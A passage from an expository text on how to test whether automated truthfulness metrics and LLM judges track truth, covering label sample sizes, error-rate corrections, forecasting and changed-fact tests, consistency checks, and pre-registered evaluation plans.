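Only false claims count towards this number. If 26% of the claims in the target population are false, experts have to label about 1,240 random claims to find 323 false ones, and if only 10% are false, they need to label about 3,230. Checking only the claims the metric rejected would be quicker, but it would miss the false claims the metric accepted, which are the errors the test is meant to count. Inserted errors can't replace the ones models make, as FEQA's results on summaries showed.

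The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same answer often share a mistake. With k claims per answer and a correlation r between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)r. For 20 false claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises the required number from 323 to about 940. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* addresses this problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs to calculate its margins of error.

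Uncertainty in the error rates also affects the corrected true rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − f)²

where n is the number of scored claims, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of false and true claims that people labelled. For the new subject in the table, with 1,000 scored claims and 323 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.79. Scoring a million more claims would still leave a margin of about three points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

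The correction is unreliable for weak judges because its denominator is small. In the labelling study by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, judging factual correctness, accepted 95% of correct answers and 65% of false ones. The denominator is therefore 0.30, and an error of two percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly seven in the corrected one. If a metric accepts true and false claims equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

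### Judges with bounded error rates

When human labels are scarce, a judge's estimated error rates can be far from the real ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by restricting the error rates to a plausible range. Its method uses a small set of items labelled by both people and the judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It then finds the combination of failure rate and permitted judge error rates that makes all the labels most probable.

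The human labels determine the range. If the method were applied to false claims and a judge accepted 3 of 10, the default range for its false acceptance rate would be about 0.18 to 0.49. If the judge accepted 30 of 100, the range would narrow to about 0.25 to 0.36. These are 75% intervals, so the real rate will lie outside them roughly a quarter of the time.

The method relies on four assumptions:

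- Each item has one of two labels, so there is no category for partly true or unsettled claims.
- Both sets are independent random samples of the same model's output.
- The judge has the same error rates in both sets.
- The range contains the judge's real error rates.

Assuming the wrong error rates biases the estimate, and collecting more data doesn't remove that bias. Which error rate matters more depends on how common false claims are. If 10% of claims are false, a mistake about how often the metric accepts true claims shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake about how often it accepts false ones.

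Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxicity and safety labels, not on truth. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that let error rates vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method can therefore save some labelling, but it still needs human labels from the target population, because labels from an old subject would give a range for the judge's error rates on that subject instead.

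### Claims settled after scoring

An evaluator can test a metric on claims about next month's events, whose outcomes the metric can't have memorised. The evaluator has to save the scores and the exact version of the metric before the events happen, then compare the scores with the outcomes.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind for models that give probabilities. They used 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 generated from news articles. The questions were settled in mid-2024, after the training data of every tested model ended. An automated web search supplied the answers to the news questions, and some of those answers were wrong, though the researchers found an error rate below 5% in their checks.

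They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

No metric can look up the result of an election that hasn't taken place, so 0.6 may be the best possible score for a forecast that turns out false. An evaluator should therefore check whether about 60% of the forecasts that score near 0.6 come true, rather than judge each score by its outcome. A metric that does well on present facts by searching reliable pages may also do badly on forecasts, since no page reports the result yet.

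Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by testing the metric on claims about existing facts that people will soon discover. While a drug trial is under way, for example, they can score the claim "This drug lowers blood pressure" and record what specialists expect. If the result surprises the specialists, the claim helps show whether the metric tracks truth or expert opinion. Such claims aren't typical, however, because people choose to run trials on questions that are important, affordable to study and still open.

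### Facts that have changed

A direct way to test whether a metric tracks truth is to score the same sentence before and after the relevant fact changes. If a museum opens at nine in May but at a different time in June, the metric should accept "The museum opens at nine" in May and reject it in June. Edit tests instead change the sentence while the facts stay the same.

The test needs controls, because a metric could also change its verdict in response to news coverage, or at random. Four kinds of case separate these explanations:

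| | The fact changed | The fact stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reports changed | A city elected a new mayor | A hoax claimed that the mayor had resigned |
| Reports stayed the same | A shop changed its hours without updating its website | A library kept its hours |

A metric changes its verdict in the left-hand column if it tracks truth, and in the top row if it follows reports. One that changes its verdict after 90 of 100 real elections and 80 of 100 hoaxes mostly follows reports. The shop is the hardest case, and a search-based metric can't be expected to pass it unless some other source records the new hours.

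A metric may fail the day after a change and pass a week later, so an evaluator should repeat the test and report the delay.

These tests cover only claims whose truth can change within a few months or years, such as those about office-holders, prices, laws and records. They don't show how well a metric judges claims about superstitions or medieval battles. The news also usually covers changes of office quickly and accurately, so a metric can do well on these tests and still fail where reporting is poor.

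### Claims checkable by proof, computation or measurement

For some claims, an evaluator can get the right answer without consulting anyone's opinion. Lin and colleagues mention that GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812, when it is 152,643. A program can produce thousands of such claims with reliable labels, and a proof checker can do the same for theorems written in a formal language. Common opinion can't explain a metric's success on these claims, since hardly anyone has an opinion about them.

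False answers need to be chosen carefully, because a metric could reject some of them without multiplying. For example, 14,812 has too few digits and ends in 2, but the product must end in 3. The false answer 152,463 is a better test because it has the right length and last digit. Its digits also add up to the same sum as the correct answer's, so it passes the check of casting out nines.

An evaluator can extend this approach to physical facts by weighing a parcel or standing outside a museum at nine to see whether it opens, although each check takes time and the instrument may be wrong. Invented names are another easy source of reliable labels. In one test, Bang and colleagues ask models about things that don't exist, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. An answer that describes the shop's collection is wrong, provided the evaluator has checked that no real shop has that name.

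Success on these claims may not carry over to others. A metric with a built-in calculator will pass the arithmetic test, but the calculator can't help score a claim about kindergarten. A metric that rejects every claim containing an unfamiliar name will pass the bookstore test, but it will also reject true claims about obscure towns.

### Items on which truth and a coincident property differ

An evaluator can also collect claims on which truth differs from a property that usually coincides with it. The example of 1,000 claims had only 40 of these, and a dedicated test would contain many more, in a balanced design. In this invented example, each cell covers 100 claims and gives the share that a metric accepts:

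| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | 95% | 40% |
| False | 60% | 5% |

The metric responds to both truth and belief, but more strongly to belief. Truth raises the acceptance rate from 32.5% to 67.5% (35 points) when averaged over belief, and belief raises it from 22.5% to 77.5% (55 points) when averaged over truth.

A similar pattern could appear if the misconceptions are harder to read. Lin and colleagues tested this with matched controls, made by changing one to three words of a TruthfulQA question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the controls but generally worse on the original questions, so awkward phrasing was probably not the main cause of their errors. The same comparison would work for a metric. For the claim about mirrors, a possible control is "Smashing a window brings bad luck."

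Evaluators shouldn't pick items because the metric gets them wrong and then report the result as its error rate. TruthfulQA shows how much such selection matters. Its developers filtered 437 questions by removing those the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, then wrote another 380 without this filter. That model's average truth score was 0.284 on the unfiltered questions and about 0.14 on the filtered ones, as calculated from the overall average. The difference was much smaller for GPT-J, which wasn't used as a filter.

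A balanced test also doesn't estimate the error rate in real use, where far fewer than half of all false claims may be popular. If 10% are popular, the metric in the table would accept 10.5% of false claims (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%). If half are, as in the balanced test, it would accept 32.5%. A random sample can be used to estimate the share that is popular. Neither test can include misconceptions that nobody has discovered yet.

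### Consistency checks on unsettled claims

An evaluator can't measure accuracy on claims that nobody can settle, but can still find some errors. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of answers that can't all be correct. For instance, a model shouldn't predict a slower men's 100-metre world record for a later year than for an earlier one.

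Suppose a metric scores a claim p at 0.7 and its negation at 0.6. If x is the best probability for p, then the best one for not-p is 1 − x, and the two errors are

|0.7 − x| and |0.6 − (1 − x)| = |x − 0.4|

The scores 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.3 apart, so at least one must be wrong by 0.15 or more, though the check doesn't show which. If the correct score, x, is 0.55, both are wrong by exactly 0.15.

Fluri and colleagues ran this check on 175 pairs of questions about future events. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but GPT-4's sums were off by an average of 0.10 and GPT-3.5-turbo's by 0.34. The less accurate forecast in each pair was therefore off by an average of at least 0.05 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

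Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would pass the check, but they don't prove whether p is true. Fluri and colleagues write that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Passing one check also doesn't imply passing another. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of pairs whose scores summed to more than 0.2 above or below 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of violations above 0.2 between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

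Paleka and colleagues examined whether consistency can at least predict accuracy. They ran ten checks on a range of forecasting models and correlated the violations with Brier scores once the questions were settled. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The researchers measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities:

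| Check | Questions from websites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional check requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both. If the probability of rain is 0.5 and the probability of a flood given rain is 0.4, the probability of both should be 0.2. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. That may partly explain why the conditional check was more informative.

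Paleka and colleagues note that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency makes a forecaster accurate. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its results improved on the checks they had targeted, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. They also cite a 2023 study in which Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA.

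To test longer-range forecasts, Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that will be settled in 2028. Until then, researchers can use the checks to find contradictions. Once the outcomes are known, they can compare them with the saved forecasts to see whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

### Deciding in advance what counts against a metric

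Almost any result can look acceptable if the evaluator chooses the standard after seeing it. A plan written beforehand should state the target population, the sampling method, the cutoff for "true" and the results that would count against the metric. For the hospital chatbot, it might contain these limits:

| Test | Result that would count against the metric |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the chatbot's claims | The whole 95% interval for the false acceptance rate lies above 0.15 |
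| Changed medical guidelines | A month later, it still accepts more than 10% of the outdated claims |
| Dose calculations with small errors | It accepts more than 5% of the wrong doses |
| Medical misconceptions with matched controls | It accepts false claims at least 10 points more often when they are popular |

The limits should depend on the harm that an accepted falsehood could cause, so a trivia game could tolerate higher ones.

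The plan should approve the metric only if the whole 95% interval for the share of false claims it accepts lies below the limit of 0.15. Suppose experts find 20 false claims in the random sample and the metric accepts 4 of them. The interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.42, which includes 0.15, so the plan should require more labels. If the rule were instead to approve a metric unless its failure is statistically significant, a poor metric would be more likely to pass with a small sample. DeShong and colleagues would keep a judge if its agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the agreement between experts, and a poor judge could meet that standard when there are few graded responses.

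Testing a metric separately on many subjects raises the risk of rejecting a sound one. If a sound metric has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The plan can allow for this by requiring a second sample in any subject where the metric fails, as long as the evaluator can't discard the first.

The plan also has to specify who may exclude claims as ambiguous. If the evaluator excludes ambiguous claims after seeing the scores, the metric's worst errors are likely to be among them. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide which claims to exclude, and the evaluator should publish the excluded claims with the results.
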